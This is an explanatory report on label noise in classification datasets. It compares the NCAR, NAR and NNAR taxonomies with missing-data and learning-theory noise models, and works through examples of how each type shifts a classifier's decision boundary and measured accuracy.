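# Label noise completely at random, at random and not at random, and how each shapes the measured robustness of classifiers

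## Wrong labels and what it means for a classifier to withstand them

Label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in a dataset, such as a photograph of a heron filed under "crane" or a healthy patient recorded as ill. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites empirical work estimating that roughly 5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Researchers study how much worse a classifier performs when it learns from partly wrong labels rather than correct ones, and which learning methods are least affected.

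In supervised classification, a learning algorithm receives examples, each of which pairs a description with a label that names its class. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses the standard example of photographs of cats and dogs, labelled "cat" or "dog". The description consists of features, which are measurable properties such as pixel values for a photograph, age and blood pressure for a patient, or word counts for an email. The algorithm uses the examples to build a classifier, a rule that takes the features of a new case and returns a class.

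Most of the notation here comes from a survey, *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014), which uses X for the features, Y for the true label (the class an example really has) and Ỹ for the observed label (the class recorded in the dataset). An error indicator E equals 1 when Y and Ỹ differ and 0 when they match. The noise rate, ε, is the share of examples with E = 1. Label noise arises by chance and changes the observed label but not the features. Deliberate sabotage of a training set is called poisoning and is a separate subject.

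A dataset usually includes the features X and the recorded labels Ỹ, but not the true labels Y or the indicator E of whether each recorded label is wrong. Most questions about label noise are therefore hard to answer on real data unless someone rechecks the labels.

### Two overlapping groups on a line

The effect of wrong labels is easier to understand if we first know what the best possible classifier would do with correct ones. The textbook chapter *Bayesian decision theory* explains this with the example of a machine that uses a measurement to tell salmon from sea bass on a conveyor belt.

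In this example, length is the only feature, the two kinds of fish are equally common, and the lengths of each follow a bell curve. On a scale where both curves have a standard deviation of 1, salmon centre on −1.25 and sea bass on +1.25. The curves overlap in the middle, where the longer salmon lie among the shorter bass.

The posterior is the probability of each class given the features. For these two curves Bayes' formula gives

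P(bass | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5x)).

A fish at x = 2 has a 99.3% probability of being a bass. The probability is 78% at x = 0.5 and exactly 50% at x = 0.

The Bayes classifier always picks the class with the larger posterior, and no classifier has a lower expected error. At any given length, the probability that a prediction is wrong equals the posterior of the other class, so picking the class with the larger posterior minimizes the chance of error at that length. Doing this at every length also minimizes the average error. Here the classifier predicts "bass" to the right of zero and "salmon" to the left. Zero is the decision boundary, the set of points where the predicted class changes. With two features the boundary would be a line or a curve, and with more it would be a surface.

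Even this classifier gets 10.6% of the fish wrong, because that share lies on the wrong side of zero, but none of these errors is label noise. A salmon at +0.5 that the dataset records as a salmon has a correct label, even if it looks odd. Frénay and Verleysen point out that a wrong label does not look odd in a region where the classes are equally likely. So nobody can find the label errors in a dataset just by picking out the examples that look odd.

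When some labels are wrong, an algorithm that treats Ỹ as the true label learns the noisy posterior, the probability of each *observed* label given the features. With enough data, it puts its boundary where the noisy posterior crosses 50%. If the crossing is still at zero, the classifier still follows the ideal rule. If the crossing has moved to +0.5, the classifier calls every fish between 0 and 0.5 a salmon although most of them are bass, and its error rises from 10.6% to 13.3%. Much of the theory of label noise is about whether the crossing moves and how far.

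### Where the errors come from

Frénay and Verleysen sort the causes of wrong labels into four groups: too little information, mistakes in labelling, subjective classes, and errors in encoding or communication.

Sometimes the material being labelled doesn't contain enough information to determine the right label. ImageNet-1k, a collection of over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes and for years the standard test in computer vision, has one class for tabby cats and another for "tiger cats", which have stripes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a grey cat whose coat pattern isn't clearly visible, so whoever labels it has to guess. Doctors face the same problem when test results are missing, or when a patient gives a different answer the second time they ask.

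In other cases, the information was available and the labeller made a mistake. In *Bugs in the Data* (2022), experts reviewed ImageNet's wildlife pictures and found that 12.3% were mislabelled. In the "crane" class, 22% of the pictures showed herons and egrets, which people often confuse with cranes. ImageNet's labelling process explains some of these errors. Automated tools proposed a label, and paid online workers confirmed whether the object was in the picture, without seeing any alternative label. A worker who sees a striped cat under the heading "tiger cat" may well click yes, and so the class contains actual tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran an image model over the training pictures in that class, it classified nearly a quarter of them as tigers. They trust that share as an estimate of the true proportion.

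When classes are subjective, it is less clear what counts as a mistake. Specialists who label the sleep stages in a night's recording agree with each other only 72% to 82% of the time, according to figures in *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026). In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn that the truth behind a label may be unknown or contested, and that a single truth may not exist. They add that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, because annotators can misread the instructions in the same way. This is a problem for the notation above, because Y presupposes a true label and for some datasets it is more of a convention.

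The most mundane wrong labels are coding slips, where someone knows the right answer but types the wrong one. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports six errors in 1,100 hand-entered values from medical records, including a male patient entered as female. Typing seems to be a small part of the problem, at least in clinical research. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled decades of published audits and found that 0.29% of fields were wrong when one person entered the data and 0.14% when two people entered it independently. When staff had to pull the values out of medical records, the figure was 6.57%. These rates cover every kind of field, not only class labels.

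Language models are a newer source. They now write labels in bulk, and their errors need not resemble those of a tired human.

The causes of wrong labels matter because they leave different patterns. A typing error can affect any record, while mistaking a heron for a crane can only happen with birds that look alike. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) draws a similar contrast between random human errors, which are probably easy to fix, and errors on examples that people find hard to classify, which seem harder to fix. Researchers therefore distinguish errors spread evenly over all examples, errors that depend on the true class, and errors that depend on the example's features.

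### Training labels, test labels and deterioration

A dataset normally has a training part, from which the algorithm learns, and a test part, on which researchers score the resulting classifier. Wrong training labels can make the classifier worse, while wrong test labels distort its score without changing the classifier itself.

ImageNet's "canoe" class has wrong labels in both the training and validation sets. The training pictures labelled "canoe" are mostly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" pictures in the validation set, which most researchers use for testing, are all kayaks. A classifier that had correctly learned what a canoe is would be marked wrong on every one of them.

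An evaluation therefore has to distinguish clean accuracy, the share of cases in which the classifier's answer matches the true label, from noisy accuracy, the share in which it matches the observed label. Diochnos makes the same distinction for errors, using "risk" for the error against honest labels and "disagreement rate" for the error against labels that may be faulty. Clean and noisy accuracy can differ widely. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of a spam filter that is wrong on 0.5% of messages and is scored against labels of which 6% are wrong. Its apparent error is more than ten times its true error in both of the following cases. If the filter's errors and the label errors never fall on the same message, the apparent error is 6.5%. If each of the filter's errors falls on a message with a wrong label, its answer matches that label, and the apparent error is 5.5%.

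Robustness to label noise is judged by clean accuracy. *Image Classification with Deep Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (Algan and Ulusoy, 2019) describes the problem as learning from the noisy distribution to find the classifier that would be best for the clean one.

That gives a definition of what it means to withstand wrong labels. Train an algorithm on clean labels and measure its clean accuracy. Train the same algorithm on the same examples with noisy labels and measure clean accuracy again, on the same test cases. The difference is the deterioration:

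deterioration = clean accuracy after clean training − clean accuracy after noisy training.

A classifier is robust to label noise if its performance drops little when it is trained on noisy labels instead of clean ones. In the strictest sense, its performance must not drop at all. The test labels must be clean in both cases, because otherwise the measured difference includes errors in the scoring as well as harm to the classifier.

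Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, provide a recent instance. Their classifier reads a short message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Trained on 2,818 messages with the labels as they stood, it answered 86.9% of 1,065 held-out messages correctly. They then replaced a share of the training labels with other options drawn at random and left the held-out labels alone. Replacing 40% of them cost 8.7 points. Replacing 10% cost 0.2 points, too little to tell from no effect in a single run. ("Clean" is relative here. A language model wrote all the labels, and an independent model disagreed with 3.5% of those in the held-out set.)

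Lost accuracy is the most studied harm of label noise, but Frénay and Verleysen list several others. A decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of simple tests on the features, tends to grow larger when some labels are wrong and to shrink again when researchers remove the mislabelled examples. Learning also takes more data. Wrong labels distort the observed class frequencies too, which matters in medicine, where studies often aim to measure those frequencies. If 10% of people have a disease and 5% of all test results are wrong, the observed share is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%, which is 40% more than the true share.

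### Same noise rate, different verdict

Measuring deterioration requires clean labels for comparison, but few real datasets have had their wrong labels identified, as Frénay and Kabán observe in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*. Most experimenters therefore start from a dataset they regard as clean and add errors themselves, a procedure known as noise injection. They have to decide how many labels to change and which ones, and they have little to guide the second choice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that work on label noise often falls back on random or class-dependent flips because the mechanisms behind real annotation errors remain poorly understood.

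How wrong labels are chosen can change a classifier's measured robustness. Khan and Misri corrupted training labels in two ways, both at an intended rate of 20%, and kept the classifier, training messages and test the same. The classifier lost 3.4 points when the wrong labels were drawn evenly from the other options, and 7.4 when each was the wrong option that models trained on clean labels scored as most plausible. These are single runs, and Khan and Misri used the held-out messages to work out which options were confusable, which they say may exaggerate the gap.

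Separate studies also disagree in this way. Frénay and Verleysen describe a comparison of four learning methods under label noise in which naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent pieces of evidence, held up best. They contrast it with another study in which decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers sometimes beat naive Bayes. The studies may have differed in more than the pattern of the errors, so we can't draw conclusions about the pattern from them alone. But together with the 3.4 and the 7.4, they raise the question central to the rest of the subject, which is why two studies with the same share of wrong labels can reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

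## The three types of label noise and the competing definitions

The usual terms for types of label noise come from Frénay and Verleysen, who classify it by what the probability of an error depends on. They assume that errors are independent, so a wrong label on one photograph doesn't change the chance of a wrong label on the next.

### What the chance of an error depends on

Frénay and Verleysen draw each type of noise as a diagram of the features X, the true label Y, the observed label Ỹ and the error indicator E. Every diagram has arrows from Y and E to Ỹ, because the observed label depends on the true class and on whether an error occurred. The types differ in which arrows point to E. An arrow from Y to E, for example, means that the chance of an error depends on the true class. The diagrams omit the link between X and Y for clarity, although no classifier could work without it.

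If no arrow runs into E, the noise is NCAR, "noisy completely at random". The chance of an error is then the same for every example:

P(E = 1) = ε.

Frénay and Verleysen compare this case to an absent-minded professor who gets labels wrong whatever is in front of him. With two classes, NCAR noise necessarily mislabels the same percentage of each class. At ε = 1/2, the labels are no more informative than coin tosses.

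An arrow from Y to E makes the noise NAR, "noisy at random". Each class now has its own error rate, and the overall rate is the average of these, weighted by how common each class is:

P(E = 1) = Σ_y P(Y = y) · P(E = 1 | Y = y).

Medical studies that compare patients with healthy controls can produce this pattern. Doctors may confirm the disease in the patients with a biopsy, which is too invasive or too expensive for the controls. The controls get a less accurate test, so more of them are mislabeled.

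If X has an arrow to E as well, the noise is NNAR, "noisy not at random". The chance of an error can now differ between two members of the same class, and the overall rate has to average over the features too:

P(E = 1) = Σ_y P(Y = y) · ∫ P(X = x | Y = y) · P(E = 1 | X = x, Y = y) dx.

The integral averages the error rate over the feature values x in class y, weighted by how often each value occurs in that class. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of automatic speech recognition, which makes more mistakes on words that sound alike. They also expect labels to be less reliable in sparse regions of the feature space, where an expert has seen few similar cases. Neither the NCAR nor the NAR model can represent errors that cluster in such regions or near a decision boundary.

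Each type contains the one before it, because an arrow allows a dependence but does not require one. NAR noise with the same error rate in every class is NCAR noise, and NNAR noise in which the features have no effect is NAR noise. In practice, people nearly always use NAR to mean that error rates differ between classes and NNAR to mean that they depend on the features.

Frénay and Verleysen write that E is independent of X under NAR noise. Strictly, this holds only among examples of the same true class. Suppose cranes are mislabeled more often than herons, but cranes with a red crown are no more likely to be mislabeled than other cranes. Photographs of birds with a red crown will still have more wrong labels than average, because most of those birds are cranes. So a link between errors and features in the data as a whole doesn't prove that the noise is NNAR.

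### One noise rate, three patterns

E records only whether a label is wrong. With more than two classes, there are several possible wrong labels, and a transition matrix gives the probability of each. Its rows correspond to the true classes y, its columns to the observed labels ỹ, and each entry is P(Ỹ = ỹ | Y = y). The diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label, and each row sums to 1.

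For NCAR noise with c classes, the usual assumption is that all wrong labels are equally likely. Frénay and Verleysen describe this process as tossing a biased coin to decide whether the label is wrong, then rolling a fair die with c − 1 faces to choose the wrong label. Every diagonal entry of the matrix is therefore 1 − ε, and every other entry is ε/(c − 1).

Take 1,000 photographs of wading birds, of which 500 show herons, 300 show cranes and 200 show egrets. With 20% NCAR noise, the transition matrix is:

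| True class | Recorded as heron | Recorded as crane | Recorded as egret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Crane | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Egret | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

On average, 100 herons, 60 cranes and 40 egrets get a wrong label, which makes 200 errors in all.

Now suppose that the labellers know herons well but often take cranes for herons. The noise is then NAR, and the matrix could be:

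| True class | Recorded as heron | Recorded as crane | Recorded as egret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Crane | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Egret | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The error rates are 10% for herons, 40% for cranes and 15% for egrets. Their average, weighted by class share, is 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 20%, so there are again 200 errors. This time 105 of them are cranes recorded as herons. The dataset now appears to contain 575 herons and 230 cranes.

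For NNAR noise, suppose the errors depend on how far away the bird is. In each class, 80% of the photographs are close-ups, and labellers get 10% of those wrong. The other 20% are distant shots, of which they get 60% wrong. The overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, again giving 200 errors. If all wrong labels are equally likely, the matrix for close-ups has 0.90 on the diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere, and the matrix for distant shots has 0.40 on the diagonal and 0.30 elsewhere.

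This example needs two matrices because its only relevant feature has two values. If the error rate varied continuously with distance, each distance would need its own matrix. If it depended on everything visible in the picture, each possible picture would need its own. Toner (2025), in *Robust Loss Functions for Machine Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, writes the general noise model as p(ỹ | y, x), the probability of an observed label given the true label and the features. The transition matrix is the special case where x can be left out.

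Averaging the two bird matrices over close-ups and distant shots gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80 on the diagonal and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10 elsewhere, which is the NCAR matrix. An expert who rechecked all 1,000 photographs and counted the errors by class would therefore expect the same table in both cases. To tell them apart, the expert would also have to sort the errors by distance.

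The types also differ in how much a researcher has to specify or estimate. With three classes, uniform NCAR noise has one unknown, ε, while NAR noise has six, because each of the three rows of the transition matrix has two free entries. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, NAR noise has 999,000 unknowns. NNAR noise replaces each of these numbers with a function of the features. A researcher who knows the true classes can estimate a transition matrix by counting, but Frénay and Verleysen note that the true classes are seldom known.

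They also warn against judging labels by the overall noise rate. If a class makes up 5% of a dataset and 90% of its labels are wrong, while all other labels are right, the noise rate is only 4.5%, even though the recorded labels are nearly useless for that class. The same can happen to a small region of the feature space under NNAR noise. They therefore suggest reporting error rates by class for NAR noise, and by class and feature value for NNAR noise.

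Wrong labels can also follow a pattern when every class has the same error rate. Suppose that 20% of herons are mislabelled as cranes, 20% of cranes as egrets and 20% of egrets as herons. Every photograph has the same chance of an error, so no arrow runs into E and the noise counts as NCAR under the diagrams. But the off-diagonal entries in each row of its transition matrix are 0.20 and 0, while under uniform noise both would be 0.10. Khan and Misri's two ways of choosing wrong labels for support messages suggest that this difference can matter a great deal.

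### The borrowed words "at random"

Frénay and Verleysen adapted the names NCAR, NAR and NNAR from the standard terms for missing data in a 2002 review by Schafer and Graham: missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) and missing not at random (MNAR). The underlying theory began with *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examined when a statistician may ignore the process that caused some values to be missing.

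*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section, illustrates the terms with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, the missing weights are MCAR, because every object had the same chance of going unweighed. If the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone recorded the surface each time, the missing weights are MAR, because objects placed on the same surface had the same chance of going unweighed. If the scale fails more often for heavy objects, the missing weights are MNAR, because the chance that a weight is missing depends on the weight itself.

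"At random" is a technical term here. The chance that a value is missing can depend on values the statistician can see, but once those are taken into account, it cannot depend on the missing values.

Statisticians have used these terms inconsistently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, note that Rubin's 1976 paper doesn't mention MCAR and instead pairs "missing at random" with another condition, "observed at random". They also found two definitions of MAR. Rubin's applies only to the pattern of missing values that occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Several of those authors still cite Rubin for their stronger version.

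The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print about whether a dataset with no missing values was missing at random (MAR). Heitjan called it MAR, but Diggle replied that it was not, because the chance of observing a value depended on the value. Seaman and colleagues explain that each was right under his own definition.

Label noise corresponds well to missing data in the "completely at random" case, where neither the error nor the gap depends on anything. The other two types don't match. Frénay and Kabán redraw the diagrams with squares for observable variables and circles for hidden ones, and Y is a circle. NAR noise is therefore not at random by Rubin's criterion, since the chance of an error depends on Y. The noise in the bird photographs that depends only on distance is NNAR, but Rubin's criterion classifies it as at random because distance is observable.

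The names are therefore the wrong way round. Frénay and Verleysen order the types by how many arrows run into E, which gives a sensible scale from simple to complex. Rubin classifies missing data by whether the statistician can observe what the missingness depends on, regardless of the number of dependencies. A reader who knows missing-data theory could easily conclude from the name that NAR noise depends on observed features.

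The practical benefit of "at random" doesn't carry over to label noise either. In missing-data theory, the phrase is part of the condition under which a statistician may ignore how the gaps arose, but calling label noise NAR doesn't justify ignoring how the errors arose. A blank in a column of weights is visible, whereas a wrong label looks like any other label. And when labels are *missing* for reasons that depend only on the features, the remaining ones are still right. Suppose 90% of the birds of a certain appearance are herons and 10% are cranes. If some of their labels are missing by chance, about 90% of the remaining labels will be "heron". If instead 30% of their labels are wrong by chance, the share labeled "heron" will be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%.

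The same problem arises in a neighbouring field, positive and unlabelled learning, where the training data has labels for some members of one class and none for the other. Medical records, for example, list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. Bekker and Davis (2020) explain in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that the field's basic assumption is that the labelled cases are "selected completely at random", a name modelled on MCAR. Under this assumption, every person with diabetes has the same chance c of having a recorded diagnosis. Bekker and Davis point out that the missing labels are not MCAR because they depend on the class, since everyone without diabetes lacks a label. The labels are missing completely at random only among people who have the disease.

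If a researcher treats everyone without a recorded diagnosis as healthy, the missing diagnoses become label noise. The flip rates are then ρ1 = 1 − c for people with diabetes and ρ0 = 0 for everyone else, so this is one-directional NAR noise. Bekker and Davis also describe a weaker assumption, "selected at random", under which the chance of a diagnosis depends on a patient's features, such as the severity of the symptoms. This produces NNAR label noise, so "at random" in their field corresponds to "not at random" in label noise research.

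### What learning theorists call the same patterns

Learning theorists, who study how many examples an algorithm needs to find a good classifier, had their own names for noise models long before 2014. Diochnos surveys these models for two classes. In most of this work the true label is a fixed function of the features, so the classes never overlap, unlike the salmon and sea bass. The flip rate η(x) is the probability that an example with features x has the wrong observed label.

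The simplest model is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988. It is NCAR noise with two classes, where every label flips with the same probability η < 1/2.

Class-conditional noise is NAR noise because each class has its own flip rate, ρ0 for class 0 and ρ1 for class 1. The usual requirement is that ρ0 + ρ1 < 1. If the sum were 1, then ρ0 would equal 1 − ρ1, so true 0s and true 1s would be equally likely to receive the label 1, and the label would give no information about the class. One rate can still exceed 1/2. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.6, most true 1s have the wrong label, but a true 1 is four times as likely as a true 0 to be labeled 1. Diochnos notes that such high rates can occur when an earlier model labels new data for a later one, because a biased model may get more than half of some cases wrong.

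Constant-partition classification noise divides all combinations of features and class into a fixed number of regions, each with its own flip rate. For example, herons and cranes, each seen close up or at a distance, would make four regions. This is class-conditional noise if the regions follow the classes alone, and a simple form of NNAR noise if they also divide the feature space.

Under Massart noise, the flip rate can vary freely with the features as long as it stays below some limit that is itself below 1/2:

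η(x) ≤ η_b < 1/2 for every x.

The correct label therefore remains more likely than the wrong one by a fixed margin at every point in the feature space. Diochnos motivates the model by observing that human experts find some examples harder to label than others. The definition allows these hard examples to lie near the boundary between the classes or far from it.

Tsybakov noise drops the fixed limit. The flip rate can come arbitrarily close to 1/2, but only for a small share of the examples. One common version requires that

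P(η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t) ≤ A · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2,

where A is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. The left side is the share of examples whose flip rate is within t of a coin toss. The right side shrinks as t does, and it shrinks faster if α is larger.

For example, let a single feature x be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the true class be 1 when x is positive and 0 when it is negative. Labellers are perfect at the two ends and guess at the boundary, with a flip rate of η(x) = ½(1 − |x|). The flip rate is within t of 1/2 when |x| is at most 2t, which holds for a fraction 2t of the examples. So 20% of examples have a flip rate of at least 0.40, but only 2% have a rate of at least 0.49. This satisfies the condition with α = 1/2 and A = 2. It is not Massart noise, because the flip rate approaches 1/2 near the boundary, so no limit below 1/2 holds for every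 example. If the labellers did slightly better, with η(x) = 0.4(1 − |x|), the noise would be Massart noise with a limit of 0.4.

Massart and Tsybakov noise are both NNAR in general, but they restrict how large the flip rate can be, whereas Frénay and Verleysen's types concern what it depends on. The same noise can therefore fit both classifications. Random classification noise is also Massart noise, with a constant flip rate. So is class-conditional noise if both its rates are below 1/2, since the class is here a function of the features. A flip rate that varies with the features may or may not exceed 1/2, and whether it does matters a great deal for the classifier.

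In malicious classification noise, an adversary gets the chance to change each label with probability η. It can then record any class, possibly taking earlier examples into account. No transition matrix can describe this noise, because the same example could get a different label depending on what came before. The noise also violates Frénay and Verleysen's assumption that errors are independent, and their survey excludes deliberate errors.

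This type of noise is milder than its name suggests. Diochnos points out that the adversary may leave some labels unchanged, so the data generally contains fewer wrong labels than under random classification noise at the same η. An adversary who can choose *which* examples to attack is more dangerous, and Diochnos counts that as poisoning.

### Disagreement over the names

Diochnos uses NAR and NNAR differently from Frénay and Verleysen. He applies NAR to all noise that arises by chance and has some structure, whether it depends on the class, the features or both. This includes Massart and Tsybakov noise. He reserves NNAR for noise in which an adversary chooses the errors, such as malicious classification noise. He acknowledges the difference and adds that the names NCAR, NAR and NNAR, unlike Rubin's, don't stand for a universally accepted division.

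Diochnos's version has the advantages of using "at random" in roughly its ordinary English sense and including adversaries. It also agrees with Rubin that noise depending only on the features is at random. But it agrees with him no better on class-conditional noise, and Rubin's "not at random" doesn't imply an adversary, since it also covers a scale that fails under heavy objects. For comparing the robustness of classifiers, the larger drawback is that Diochnos's NAR groups errors that depend only on the class with errors concentrated at the boundary, and these can affect a classifier very differently.

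Sáez (2022), in *Noise Models in Classification*, reviewed 72 procedures that researchers use to add noise to data, three quarters of which affect only the labels. He found that most had no name in the studies that used them, and that the names that did exist often conflicted.

"Symmetric" noise can mean that a share ρ of the labels changes to one of the *other* classes, or that a share ρ is redrawn from *all* classes, including the original one. At ρ = 20%, the first procedure makes 20% of the labels wrong. The second makes 13.3% wrong with three classes and 10% with two, because some redrawn labels are still correct. Two studies of "20% symmetric noise" may therefore have different noise rates.

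"Asymmetric" is used even less consistently. According to Sáez, some authors use it when the classes have different error rates, and others when some wrong labels are more likely than others. It can also mean that mislabeled examples of each class always get the same wrong label, or the label of the next class on a list. In two-class problems, it sometimes means that only one class has errors. "Non-uniform" noise may depend on the features in one study and on the class in another.

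Sáez traces much of the confusion to a failure to separate how a noise procedure selects the examples to corrupt from how it chooses their new labels. He proposes three-part names that specify the selection, the replacement and the kind of data affected. "Symmetric uniform label noise" selects each example with equal probability and replaces its label with a different one chosen at random. "Symmetric next-class label noise" selects examples the same way but changes each label to the next class, as in the example where herons became cranes and cranes became egrets. The names are clumsy but mostly clear. "Gaussian borderline label noise" selects examples by their distance from the boundary, using a bell curve, but with three or more classes the name doesn't specify which wrong label they receive.

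Sáez also adds a fourth type, "noisy partially at random" (NPAR), for procedures that select examples by their features alone. He argues that Frénay and Verleysen did not cover this case, because their NNAR noise depends on both the features and the class. Their diagram does have arrows for both, but they also call NNAR the most general type. If an arrow allows a dependence without requiring it, NNAR includes noise that depends on the features alone.

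The table below applies each set of names to the same five patterns. The last column treats label errors as if they were missing data.

| The chance of an error depends on | Example | Frénay and Verleysen | Diochnos | Sáez | Rubin's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random classification noise | NCAR | NCAR | NCAR | Completely at random |
| The true class | Class-conditional noise | NAR | NAR | NAR | Not at random |
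| The features | Bird photographs with errors that depend on distance | NNAR | NAR | NPAR | At random |
| The features and the true class | Constant-partition noise with regions for both | NNAR | NAR | NNAR | Not at random |
| An adversary's choices | Malicious classification noise | Excluded | NNAR | No category | No equivalent |

From here on, this report uses NCAR, NAR and NNAR as Frénay and Verleysen define them, with NNAR including noise that depends on the features alone. The scheme does not cover adversaries. This report also refines the definitions for noise that gives every example the same chance of an error but makes some wrong labels more likely than others. Noise is NCAR if every example has the same chance of an error and all wrong labels are equally likely, NAR if any other single transition matrix applies to all examples, and NNAR if the matrix changes with the features. Moving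 20% of every class to the next class on a list is therefore NAR noise, consistent with the common practice of calling it asymmetric. With two classes, the refinement changes nothing because each example has only one possible wrong label.

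## Why evenly spread and class-dependent errors often do little harm

A fifth of the labels in a dataset can be wrong without moving the best decision boundary. Whether it moves depends on where the noisy posterior crosses 50%, which can be found with simple algebra under NCAR and NAR noise.

### How constant flip rates change the posterior

Take two classes, 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the clean posterior of class 1. An example can end up with the label 1 in two ways. Either it is a true 1 and keeps its label, which has probability p(x)(1 − ρ1), or it is a true 0 and its label flips, which has probability (1 − p(x))ρ0. The sum is the noisy posterior:

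P(Ỹ = 1 | x) = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) · p(x) + ρ0.

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same relation for the posteriors that a classifier learns from noisy labels. The noise narrows the posterior's possible range from [0, 1] to [ρ0, 1 − ρ1].

Under NCAR noise both flip rates equal ε. Putting that into the formula and subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

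P(Ỹ = 1 | x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε) · (p(x) − 1/2).

If ε is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive and the two sides have the same sign. So the more probable class stays more probable at every x, however much the classes overlap. The noise only shrinks its majority, as in the earlier example, where 30% noise turned 90% herons into 66% "heron" labels. At ε = 1/2 the majority disappears, and above 1/2 it reverses.

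Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature x, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 for class 0 and +1 for class 1. The clean posterior of class 1 is p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), the best boundary is x = 0, and the Bayes classifier gets 84.1% of cases right. With 20% NCAR noise, the noisy posterior is 0.6 · p(x) + 0.2. This still crosses 1/2 at x = 0, so the best boundary doesn't move, clean accuracy stays at 84.1% and the deterioration is zero.

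### When one class loses more labels than the other

Under NAR noise, setting the noisy posterior equal to 1/2 and solving for p(x) gives the clean posterior at which the decision now switches:

p* = (1/2 − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

This is 1/2 if the two rates are equal and something else if they are not.

Suppose the labellers in the two-group example record 40% of the true 1s as 0 and make no mistakes on the true 0s. Half the examples are 1s, so 20% of all labels are wrong, as before. But p* is now 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, which the clean posterior reaches at x = 0.80. Between 0 and 0.80, most examples are 1s but most labels are 0s. A classifier that follows the labels gets 96.4% of the true 0s right but only 57.7% of the true 1s. Its overall accuracy is 77.1%, which is 7 points lower than with clean labels or with NCAR noise at the same rate.

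The loss grows slowly at first and then quickly:

| Wrong labels overall | Accuracy under NCAR noise | True 1s recorded as 0 under one-sided noise | Best boundary for the noisy labels | Accuracy under one-sided noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1% | 0% | 0 | 84.1% |
| 5% | 84.1% | 10% | 0.11 | 84.0% |
| 10% | 84.1% | 20% | 0.26 | 83.4% |
| 15% | 84.1% | 30% | 0.46 | 81.7% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 40% | 0.80 | 77.1% |
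| 25% | 84.1% | 50% | none | 50.0% |

Modest class-dependent noise does little harm because it shifts the boundary only slightly. The two classes are almost equally likely near the correct boundary, so a classifier that picks the wrong one there is wrong only slightly more often. In the last row, the noisy posterior of class 1 stays below 1/2 everywhere, so the classifier always predicts class 0. The same happens with the flip rates ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.6 from the previous section, where this posterior never exceeds 0.4.

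Even with unequal rates, the noisy posterior rises whenever the clean one does, as long as ρ0 + ρ1 is below 1, so both rank the examples in the same order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this to a problem in astronomy, notes that an algorithm can learn an optimal scoring function directly from such labels, and that the only difficulty is choosing the cut-off. According to *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023), an example whose true class is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a noisy posterior of (1 − ρ1 + ρ0)/2. In the two-group example, this is 0.3, so predicting 1 whenever the noisy posterior exceeds 0.3, rather than 0.5, would restore the full 84.1%.

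However, this requires knowing the flip rates. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that without them the noisy data don't determine the Bayes classifier in most classification problems. For example, a second dataset with no label errors would contain exactly the same records as the noisy one if 40% of what looked like true 1s actually belonged to class 0, but its best boundary really would be 0.80. Toner argues that because an algorithm has only the recorded data to work from, it must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

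A researcher also cannot find the right boundary by checking against more labels of the same kind. On the one-sided noisy labels, the wrong boundary at 0.80 scores higher (74.0%) than the correct one at 0 (70.5%).

### Tipping points with more than two classes

For c classes and uniform NCAR noise, Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, write the noisy posterior of class k as

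P(Ỹ = k | x) = (1 − cε/(c − 1)) · P(Y = k | x) + ε/(c − 1).

The last term is the same for every class, so it can't change their order. The order stays the same as long as the factor in front of the clean posterior is positive, that is, while ε is below (c − 1)/c. Oyen and colleagues call this threshold the tipping point. It is 50% for two classes, 67% for three, 90% for ten and 99.9% for ImageNet's thousand.

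A dataset with 80% wrong labels can still be useful if the errors are spread evenly. With ten classes, the true label appears on 20% of the examples of a class and each of the nine wrong labels on only 8.9%, so the true label is still the most common.

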